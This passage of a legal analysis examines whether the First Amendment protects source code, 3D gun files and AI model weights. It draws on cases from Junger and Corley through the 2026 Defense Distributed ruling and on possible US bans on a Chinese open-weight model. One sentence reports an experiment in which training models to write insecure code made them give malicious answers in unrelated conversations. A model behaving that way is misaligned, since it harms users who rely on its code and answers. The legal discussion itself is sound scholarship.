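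In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed with the trial court and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court went further than the *Bernstein* panel because it did not require evidence of how people in a particular field actually used source code.

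Protecting code as speech did not make the licence requirement unconstitutional. The judges thought a court should consider what code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it, and they told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding of the two main tests for laws that burden speech. Commerce had by then changed its regulations, and the appeals court returned the case without ruling on either version.

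### *Corley* and intermediate scrutiny

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* shows how a government can win even after a court accepts that code is speech. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying, and a program called DeCSS removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program's source code and object code on his website. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for getting around copy protection, and a trial judge in New York ordered Corley to remove DeCSS and stop linking to other sites that offered it.

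Corley appealed to the Second Circuit. In 2001, the court accepted that DeCSS was speech, as both source code and object code, because a programmer could learn something from reading it, but it still upheld the order.

The choice of test largely decided the case. If a law restricts speech because of its message, a court applies strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. If the law restricts speech for some other reason, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the government need only show that the law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

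The Second Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny because the Act restricted DeCSS for what it made a computer do. The Act would have applied equally to a program that no human could read. The government had a substantial interest in preventing people from unlocking copyrighted films, and that interest was unrelated to Corley's views. The government did not have to choose the least restrictive rule, and Corley had not identified another way to protect the films nearly as well. He could still write about DVD encryption and criticise the Act, as long as he left out the program.

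DeCSS was already on many other websites when the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, issued the injunction. Corley had argued that it was too late for an injunction to do any good. This troubled Kaplan, but he decided that refusing one would reward people for spreading a forbidden program quickly. So Corley had no right to keep offering his copy just because others were available.

In *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated only some uses of a program as speech. A year earlier, in a case about software that signaled customers when to trade commodities, it had ruled that instructions users follow mechanically are not protected. As Krause reads *Corley*, a programmer's communication with a computer is never speech, communication with an ordinary user sometimes is, and communication with another programmer generally is.

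The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another challenge to the 1998 Act. The government conceded that code could be speech, but the court still declined to block the law.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed's gun files raised the same questions, but for more than a decade the courts mostly avoided answering them. In 2015 a trial judge in Texas assumed that the files were speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and refused to grant the group a temporary order against the State Department. The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016 because nobody could undo publication. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the State Department had violated the First Amendment. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought it probably had.

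The 2018 settlement created no precedent either, since a settlement binds only the parties. The State Department agreed to allow publication and to pay almost $40,000 towards the group's legal costs. Several states sued. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement on 31 July, a day before it was due to take full effect, mainly because the department had not followed the required procedures.

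New Jersey had meanwhile threatened Defense Distributed with a lawsuit, and that November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, challenged the law. The two sides then spent years arguing about where the case should be heard. The Fifth Circuit ruled that a Texas judge should not have transferred it to New Jersey, but the New Jersey court refused to send it back.

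In 2023 the New Jersey judge dismissed the complaint because it did not explain the files well enough to show that they were speech. He offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, but they appealed instead.

### The Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Krause agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that courts cannot assume it does, because all code is functional. Anyone challenging a law must show that the particular use of code the law burdens involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code that is purely functional and has no expressive purpose or use.

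A court applying this test considers the kind of code (source or object code, for example), how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause did not rank these factors or explain how much expression is enough.

She argued mainly that an act does not become speech just because it can communicate something. Robbing a bank would teach people how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. She added that if all code were protected, laws against ransomware would be hard to justify. The bank comparison does not quite fit a published file, because a robbery does harm while it teaches, whereas a gun file does none until somebody prints it. Her ransomware example is better, though a court that treated ransomware as speech could still uphold a ban on it, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS.

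The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court had treated information as speech in cases about a secretly recorded phone call and pharmacy records. Krause replied that the call was a conversation about union bargaining, which is plainly speech. In the pharmacy case, she said, the Court had objected to a law that discriminated against certain speakers' views, and had not decided whether the records were speech. She thought code was more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have compared to a compass because pilots rely on it as a tool.

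The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion supported her approach, since Fletcher had relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code. *Corley* also supported it, because the Second Circuit had asked who was communicating with whom. But she rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. She wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing.

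### What a challenger must plead

Under the ruling, a complaint must contain facts that identify the files the law actually restricts and explain what those files communicate, to whom and how.

The judges found that Defense Distributed's complaint did neither. It listed technical formats such as .stl and .igs without saying which ones a printer could use. It also included plain-text files about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict. The plaintiffs asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but courts do not accept such bare conclusions. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the files do not run by themselves, and that a person needs other software, equipment and judgment to make a gun.

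The judges left open the possibility that gun files are speech. They recognised that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and they did not consider what level of scrutiny would apply or whether the law was a prior restraint. Another publisher could win with a more detailed complaint, but these plaintiffs cannot simply file a new one because the court dismissed their case with prejudice.

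### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) raises the dispute over where the case should be heard and the question of when the First Amendment covers code.

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about the order of the analysis. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, a court accepts that source code is speech and considers its function when deciding whether the government can regulate it. Under the Third Circuit's new ruling, the code's function can keep the First Amendment from applying at all. Blackman and Flores compare code with threats and incitement, which remain speech even though their practical effects may justify punishment. They also object that publishers of unfamiliar technology would have to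 provide something close to expert evidence before a case had properly begun. A federal judge in Florida, which is outside both circuits, adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the ruling.

The disagreement is real, but this may be a poor case for resolving it. *Junger* concerned source code, and a three-dimensional model of a gun part is not obviously source code. The Third Circuit also faulted the plaintiffs for not showing which of their files the New Jersey law covered, and that problem would remain even if the Supreme Court preferred *Junger*. The plaintiffs' complaint about demanding pleading rules is also hard to sympathize with, because they turned down the chance to add facts.

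New Jersey first told the Supreme Court that it would not respond to the petition. The justices had been due to consider it on 9 October, but on 24 September the Court asked the state for a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) showed no new date for considering the petition and no decision on whether to hear the case.

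### The rule in each circuit today

Until the Supreme Court rules, the result can depend on where somebody sues. If a programmer challenged a restriction on source code with a short, general complaint, a court in Cleveland would probably accept that the First Amendment covers the code, while a court in Newark would probably dismiss the case. In San Francisco, where many AI companies would naturally sue, the judge would have no appeals ruling that settles the question.

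| Circuit | Does the First Amendment cover code? | What the trial judge does next |
|---|---|---|
| Second (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | Yes, for source or object code that conveys information to a programmer | Applies intermediate scrutiny if the law targets what the code does |
| Third (New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware) | Only if the challenger pleads facts showing expressive use | Chooses the level of scrutiny, which the 2026 ruling left open |
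| Fifth (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | The 2016 gun-file ruling did not decide | May refuse a temporary order because publication is irreversible |
| Sixth (Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky, Tennessee) | Yes for source code; *Junger* did not decide on object code | Applies intermediate scrutiny if the law targets what the code does |
| Ninth (California and eight other western states) | No binding rule, because the court withdrew *Bernstein* | May follow *Bernstein*'s reasoning or another circuit's |
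| D.C. (Washington) | Probably yes, though the government conceded the point in *Green* | Applies intermediate scrutiny if the law targets what the code does |

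## Whether the First Amendment protects publishing, receiving and running weights

The cases on computer code do not settle whether model weights are speech. Kimi K3's weights are as unreadable as object code, and they were not compiled from source code that a person wrote. Even if weights are not speech, a law against them could still violate the First Amendment rights of Americans who want to receive them or use them to write.

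The First Amendment is more likely to protect the smaller files that come with the weights than the weights themselves. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. That reasoning would probably cover K3's Python code, so a carefully written law would restrict only the weights.

### The argument that weights are not speech

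*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) compares the Python code for a toy model with a sample of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from the weights. Rozenshtein concludes that people don't generally use weights to express ideas to each other, and that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine.

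An engineer can still learn something by studying a model's weights. Rozenshtein answers this point with an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the *Junger* decision. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning every object would be speech about itself.

In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) apply the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it. They argue that weights fail both parts because an algorithm calculates them and nobody can read them.

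Salib and his co-authors make a similar argument about a model's answers. Developers build a chatbot to talk about almost anything, including subjects they know nothing about. If it describes the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, its developer has not expressed a view on rootworms. They therefore treat models as tools for expression, which receive weaker protection than speech itself. They still think a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

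### The argument that they are

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes the program that runs a model from the weights. The program is a set of instructions, and the government can often regulate instructions for what they do. The weights are data, and in a language model they represent a huge collection of human writing that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company does it with algorithms. Paradis asks why speech should lose its protection when a developer encodes it as weights.

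He limits the argument to language models, so a model of protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data get. He also says the choice of training text can express a point of view. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese officials seem to agree that models carry ideas, since they audit both the training data and the answers.

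*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects models' answers and developers' training choices, but it does not make that argument for the weight files. Barthold compares a developer who chooses data, training goals and safeguards to a newspaper editor. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, was not persuaded by a similar argument and let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.ai. She doubted that a human had made an expressive choice behind the chatbot's words. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land either. The lawsuit settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

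The comparison with an editor works best for a model that its developer trained to express a view, such as the chatbot the Chinese Communist Party built around Xi Jinping's political philosophy. It works less well for K3, which people value mostly for its usefulness. *NetChoice* also concerned feeds that people read, and as Barthold acknowledges, the Court did not strictly need that part of its opinion to decide the case.

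### Music files, padlocks and video games

The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects them. Nobody can read an MP3 file by looking at its numbers, but a law against the file would restrict the song. Paradis makes the same point about digital images and CD-ROMs.

But a music player turns the file into the same song every time, and somebody composed that song, whereas nobody composed the answer K3 will give tomorrow. Paradis concedes that language models abstract their source material much more than ordinary compression does, and that they generally don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. He sees no reason in existing law why this should matter. A judge might well disagree, because the message that a ban suppresses is easy to identify for a song but hard to identify for K3.

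The padlock comparison is also weak because people can learn only about padlocks from a padlock, while they can learn about tax law or the French Revolution from K3. Kerr's example is a good answer to the claim that weights are speech because engineers can study them, but it does not address Paradis's argument, which depends on the human writing that went into the model.

Video games are the hardest example for Rozenshtein, who thinks their object code is not speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, and struck down a California law against selling violent ones to children. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a game, because the ban would stop people from playing it. He also accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights in the same way, but adds that most people use models through an online service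 and don't need the weights. That was a fair reply in 2024, but it would not help the government if it also banned American companies from running K3 for customers.

### Reading meaning out of weights

Researchers can now recover some of what a model has learned. In May 2024 a team at Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity inside one of the company's models and matched many of them to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team strengthened the pattern for the bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

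This work gives Paradis some support, because it shows that a model can contain organised representations of the world. But the researchers had to run the model and analyse its activity with other software, as Rozenshtein would have predicted. Salib and colleagues point out that leading experts need months of work and a lot of computing even to begin understanding a medium-sized model. Better tools might eventually let an engineer open K3 and read a summary of its contents. That would weaken the claim that nobody can read weights, but not the claim that nobody wrote them.

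The research could matter more under the Third Circuit's test, which depends on how people use the particular code that a law restricts. Suppose a researcher alters one pattern in K3 and sends the new weights to a colleague so the colleague can check her finding. Unlike a company that runs K3 to sort invoices, she is using the weights much as cryptographers used Daniel Bernstein's source code. A court could protect the researcher without striking down the whole law, and Congress could avoid most of the problem by exempting research.

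### Whose rights a restriction would affect

Moonshot, which published K3 from China, has the weakest First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot could not rely on the Amendment even if weights were speech. If they were, an American who publishes a compressed or fine-tuned version of K3 could rely on it.

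A US company that stores weights for download might claim the same editorial freedom as a social media company. Hugging Face accepts almost everything, so it seems to exercise little editorial judgment. But in a 1995 case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court ruled that organisers can combine many voices without shaping each one's message and still keep First Amendment protection. A host could also cite *Smith v. California* (1959), which struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer lawful books. A repository facing large fines for derivatives of K3 that it could not recognise would have the same reason to remove lawful models. *Smith* helps only if the First Amendment protects some of those models, since the Court was worried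 about the public's access to protected books.

A US business that builds on K3, or a private person who runs it, has a First Amendment claim as a user. Restricting the tools of speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. EFF, writing in 2026 about the export controls on Anthropic's closed models, argued that freedom of expression requires access to software tools such as language models. The claim is weaker when people have good substitutes, such as drafting a pamphlet with another model or by hand.

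### The right to receive foreign material

An American can also claim a right to receive K3, even if Moonshot itself lacks First Amendment rights. In 1962 Congress ordered the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the mail unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after officials held his copy of the *Peking Review*.

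In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for Lamont on the narrow ground that the government could not make people ask in writing for their own mail. The Court reasoned that teachers and people with security clearances might be afraid to ask for something officials had condemned. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that the senders' rights might have been a difficult question, but that the addressees were asserting their own. He thought free speech would mean little if willing readers could not receive it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to establish that listeners have rights independent of speakers. It was also the first in which the Court struck down an act of Congress under the First Amendment.

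Like the *Peking Review*, K3 is a Chinese product that some Americans want to receive. The magazine is clearly speech, but K3's weights may not be. If they are only a machine part, *Lamont* gives Americans no more right to download them than to import a Chinese engine. Barthold avoids this problem by applying the right to receive speech to K3's answers, which people read. He argues that this right belongs to the reader, so it doesn't matter whether a human wrote the answers. No Supreme Court decision goes quite that far, and even in *Lamont*, people had written the propaganda.

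### *TikTok v. Garland*

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, complained that officials were using nearly the same arguments against Chinese AI they had used against TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, so the government would certainly cite that ruling to defend a law against K3.

The Supreme Court had only a week after oral argument to decide the TikTok case. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who controlled the app. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the law applied whatever people said on TikTok and because the government had a reason for it that was unrelated to their speech. That reason was that TikTok collected a great deal of data from Americans, including the names and photographs in some users' contact lists, and Chinese law could force its owner to hand the data over.

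TikTok argued that China was unlikely to make it hand over user data, but the justices deferred to the government's judgment about a foreign threat. TikTok also suggested using disclosure rules and limits on data sharing instead, but the Court said the government need not choose the mildest law that would work, as long as the law does not go substantially further than necessary.

The government's second reason for the law was to stop China from secretly changing what Americans saw. The Court did not decide whether this reason was legitimate, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad the Court had not endorsed the second reason. He thought others might use the term "editorial discretion" for what the government called covert manipulation.

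Data collection is a poor reason for restricting K3's weights, because copies that run outside Moonshot's own service send the company no data. The TikTok ruling would support a ban on Moonshot's online service, which receives customers' questions. The government would need a different reason to restrict the weights, and the Court warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry.

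The government could defend a ban on K3 by arguing that the model writes insecure code, helps with cyberattacks, or came from illegal copying of an American model. These reasons don't depend on the views expressed in K3's output, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. If the government argued that K3 spreads Chinese propaganda, it would be objecting to a message, and the ban would face strict scrutiny. If members of Congress talked mostly about propaganda while passing the ban, challengers could use those statements as evidence that it was aimed at the message.

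Even the argument about cyberattacks is open to challenge, because the Court noted in *TikTok* that a law can depend on content if it defines speech by its "function or purpose". If weights are speech, a challenger could say that a ban on models that help hackers defines speech in this way. The government would cite *Corley* and the other code cases, in which judges treated what a program does as separate from what it expresses. Salib and his co-authors expect the government to win this argument, and they are probably right, given the existing appeals rulings.

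A ban on Chinese models alone would also need a reason connected to their origin. TikTok's Chinese ownership mattered because it gave China access to user data, but an American open-weight model with K3's hacking ability would be just as useful to a criminal. A challenger could point to the safety tests for all models that Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes. This alternative would not by itself defeat a ban under intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny would require the government to show why the tests were not enough.

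### How courts would test four restrictions

The table lists the test a court would most likely apply to each restriction. A court that found no First Amendment interest would ask only whether the government had a rational reason for the restriction, which is very easy to show.

| Restriction | If weights are speech | If weights are only a tool for speech |
|---|---|---|
| A licence before publication | Rules on prior restraint, plus strict scrutiny if officials judge what a model says | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
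| A ban on hosting | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict if the law targets ideas | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| A ban on downloading | The same, with a separate claim under *Lamont* | Intermediate scrutiny at most |
| A purchasing rule | Usually no special test | Usually no special test |

### A licence before publication

Mark and Scher distinguish a licensing scheme from a direct order not to publish. To justify a direct order, such as the one against *The Progressive*, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They doubt the government could prove this about AI without hard evidence of destruction.

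Mark and Scher call a licensing scheme an administrative prior restraint and consider it much easier to defend. It should have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government should have to justify a refusal. They say that a scheme does not need these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. That is slightly overstated, because in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the case they cite, the Supreme Court still required adequate standards and effective court review.

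They have in mind an approval process like the one for aircraft, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it. The tests would check for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and not for political opinions. But a language model's behaviour consists mostly of text, so a court might decide that officials were judging content. A developer that retrained a model to pass the tests might also unintentionally change what the model said about politics. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them give malicious answers in unrelated conversations.

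If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to list the dangers precisely and use tests that covered little else, but it would not have to wait for a disaster. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach listed terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that those groups were about to attack the United States. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for language models, points out that national security laws sometimes survive it.

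The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would be a bad template for restricting publication, because it gave no standards for granting a licence. If weights are speech, a similar letter to an American developer about to publish a model would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge. EFF considers export controls especially suspect when officials impose them unilaterally, without clear and fair standards. Vagle's proposal to build speech protections into any licensing law seems sensible, since deadlines and court review would burden the government much less than having a court strike down the whole scheme.

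A licensing requirement would come too late for K3, because the original weights are already on servers around the world. If an American asked to publish another compressed version, officials would have to explain what harm a refusal could still prevent. They would have a much better case for refusing to license a new American model that nobody had yet copied.

### A ban on hosting

To defend a hosting ban under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence of an important danger, but the ban would not have to remove every copy. The Court said in *TikTok* that the government can address part of a problem without solving all of it, and the judge in *Corley* ordered one website to remove DeCSS even though many other sites had it.

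Wide availability would still affect which of the government's reasons were convincing. A ban on American hosts would hardly hinder a skilled foreign hacker, who could get K3 from a Chinese platform. It would do much more to keep American companies from building a model with hidden flaws into their products, because most of them get their models from well-known hosts. The government would therefore have a stronger case if it cited insecure code rather than foreign hackers, provided it had test results for K3.

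Under strict scrutiny, the existing copies would be a more serious problem for the government. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. It reasoned partly that punishing people for spreading information that is already public is unlikely to achieve much. A host could make the same argument about K3's weights.

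A narrower California hosting restriction takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids platforms that offer weights for download to "knowingly make available" a system without the disclosures that state law requires, as quoted in the blog post *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*. The word "knowingly" reduces the problem in *Smith*, because a host that does not know it is breaking the rule does not violate it.

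### A ban on downloading

A download ban would apply directly to the person who wants the model. The government would have to explain why her own use was dangerous, which would be difficult if she ran K3 on a private machine to translate letters. The government's interest in preventing cyberattacks would apply to only a few users, and criminal law already forbids the attacks.

A milder rule might let people download Chinese models after registering with the government. If weights are speech, this would closely resemble the reply card in *Lamont*. Registering could worry a government employee in 2026 much as returning the card might have worried a schoolteacher then. The government lost that case in 1965 after arguing that returning the card was a mere inconvenience. Justice Brennan also rejected the argument that America could restrict foreign publications because the countries that sent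 them restricted American ones.

A ban on new downloads would be less useful because copies are already in the country, and a law against possessing those copies would raise further questions about privacy at home. The government could instead require companies to disclose which models they use or how developers trained them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that a state law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The ruling suggests that a disclosure requirement is easier to defend than a ban, although the case did not concern weights.

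### A purchasing rule

The government would have to prove the least to defend a rule about its own purchases. Even Barthold, who opposes nearly all regulation of models' answers, accepts that President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" may be constitutional because it covers only models the government uses. A rule that kept K3 off federal computers for security reasons would be even easier to justify.

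The First Amendment becomes relevant if the government uses a contract to control what a supplier does outside that contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS abroad. A contractor could cite that case against a rule that forbade it to use K3 even for private customers. The contractor would have to show that using K3 was part of its own speech, which would be hard if it used the model to process invoices. A company that lost contracts because it had criticised the government's AI policy would have a much stronger claim, as Anthropic's success in the California court shows.

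Wide availability does not weaken the government's case here, because an agency can refuse to run K3 on its own computers even if everyone else has a copy.

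## Laws against possessing or using a model

The American laws discussed so far would hardly affect a private person who already has a copy of Kimi K3. Most of them restrict exports, business dealings or government purchases. IEEPA and Commerce's rules on foreign technology also cover the use of property, but only where a foreign party such as Moonshot still has an interest in it. To reach private copies reliably, Congress would have to make possession or use an offence in itself. It has done this for narcotics, machine guns and some kinds of images, but not for AI models.

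### Senator Hawley's bill

The closest American proposal is S. 321, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would ban imports of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment.

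News reports at the time warned that Americans could go to prison for 20 years for downloading DeepSeek. That was a fair reading of the import ban, because the bill uses the penalties in the 2018 export statute. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Any violation could bring a civil fine of about $374,000 at the 2025 rate or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

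The bill has no clause against possessing or using a Chinese model. Someone who downloaded K3 before the ban could keep and run it. So could someone who later copied it from a disk already in the country, since nothing would have crossed the border. It is less clear whether someone could download K3 from an American server. Whoever put the file there may have imported it, but the person who downloaded it arguably did not.

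A second part of the bill would forbid Americans to do AI research or development for or with Chinese companies and universities, or to transfer research information directly to or from them. A US business could probably still fine-tune K3 by itself, but an engineer who sent Moonshot a correction might break the law. The maximum fines would be $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and offenders would also lose federal contracts and grants. This part carries no prison term, but a non-citizen could be deported.

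The definitions cover any intellectual property, including any copyrighted work, that "could be used to contribute to" AI. An American who imported a Chinese textbook on machine learning would therefore break the import ban. A ban that broad would be very hard to defend after *Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*.

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

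### The British offence

The United Kingdom has banned possession of a much narrower class of models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a weight file qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

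As the section is worded, prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner knew what the model was for. He has a defence if he proves that he did not know and had no cause to suspect. He also has a defence if somebody sent him the model without being asked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect criminal investigators, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online-safety regulator. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out.

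The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but it lets ministers decide when most of its provisions start. Only some began on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). On 25 August, the government's online text of the Act still marked section 72 as not in force.

The same Act is less strict about tools for making fake intimate pictures. Its section on *Purported intimate image generators* covers people who make or supply these tools. The EU's new ban on similar systems also targets providers, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026).

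### Defining the forbidden model

The British offence depends on what a model was made or adapted to do, so it covers an image generator trained on abuse images but not an ordinary one. Prosecutors can prove the purpose from the training data, the file name, the forum where people shared the model or the uploader's instructions. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to keep such a model, so the ban burdens few innocent people.

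Since 1968, a similar US federal law has made it a crime to possess a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting conversations. A microphone hidden in a wall socket can qualify, but a mobile phone does not, even though people can use one to eavesdrop.

K3 is a general-purpose model, so an offence based on a model's purpose would cover only a version that somebody had adapted for, say, cyberattacks. Congress would need a different test to cover the original files.

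| Test for a forbidden model | What prosecutors would have to prove | Main difficulty with K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Somebody made or adapted it for crime | Leaves out K3 as Moonshot posted it |
| Ability | It can, for example, build a working cyberattack tool | The owner may not know, and the result depends on the test |
| Origin | A Chinese company developed it | Covers harmless uses, and a renamed file hides its origin |
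| Descent | It contains or derives from K3's weights | Distilled models are very hard to identify |

The test based on descent is probably the most workable, because an expert with both files can check it. But a legislator who chose it would have to explain why a hobbyist should be a criminal for translating recipes with K3 but not for doing so with an equally capable American model.

### Federal power over private copies

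Congress can pass laws only under powers the Constitution gives it, and the obvious one here is its power over interstate and foreign commerce. The leading case on private possession is about cannabis. In 2002 federal agents destroyed six plants that Diane Monson was growing for her own medical use, which California law allowed. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that their cannabis had never entered interstate commerce.

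In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005, Justia), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may ban even home-grown cannabis if it has a rational basis for thinking that an exception would undermine its control of the national market. The challengers lost even though one of them, Raich, got her cannabis for free. The Court distinguished *United States v. Lopez* (1995), where it had struck down a ban on guns near schools because that law had nothing to do with commerce.

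A ban on possessing K3 should pass this test fairly easily, because the weights came from China over the internet and companies sell access to them. Congress would be safest putting the offence in a wider law on hosting and selling such models, because the Court treated the ban on home-grown cannabis as one part of a comprehensive scheme.

### Possession at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, though it could have punished him for selling them. The Court made an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which allows states to ban possession of abuse images of real children. The Court reasoned that a ban shrinks the market that leads people to abuse children and encourages owners to destroy images that continue to harm the victims.

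In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit had to decide which precedent covered AI images. Prosecutors say that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children. They concede that the images in the charges show no real child. On 25 August the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, because *Stanley* protected him at home and *Osborne* did not apply. He still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The judges were concerned about where the precedents draw the line, but said only the Supreme Court could move it. Calvert (2026) has called on the Court to do so in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. As Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*,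 Britain has no real counterpart to *Stanley*, which is one reason Parliament could write a possession offence so freely.

*Anderegg* protected pictures, not the model that made them. Whether *Stanley* would protect K3 on a home disk depends largely on whether weights are speech. If they are only a tool, *Stanley* does not help the owner, because the Court said in a footnote that governments may still ban possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. If weights are speech, the owner has a strong claim, and the government would have difficulty relying on *Osborne*, since no child or other victim appears in K3's files. The government would have a better argument from another part of the same footnote, where the Court cited the Espionage Act and left open whether compelling reasons could justify a ban on keeping material that might injure the United States.

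*Stanley* would not necessarily protect the download either. In 1973 the Court refused to extend it to people who imported obscene films, or carried them across state lines, for private use. Those rulings concerned obscenity, which has little First Amendment protection outside the home, so they would not automatically apply to K3 if weights were ordinary speech.

### Fair notice

A criminal law must be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. A ban on "Kimi K3 and any model that contains its weights" would probably be clear enough. A ban on models "derived in material part" from K3 would be much riskier, because even engineers might disagree about whether it covers a model trained on some of K3's answers.

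People must also have a fair chance to find out that the law applies to them. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a former convict, because she had no reason to know of the duty and had done nothing except live in the city. Someone who downloaded K3 lawfully and forgot about it would be in a similar position. Mark and Scher call the due-process risks of a licensing scheme for new models negligible, but such a scheme would mostly affect companies that apply for a licence, which would almost certainly know about it.

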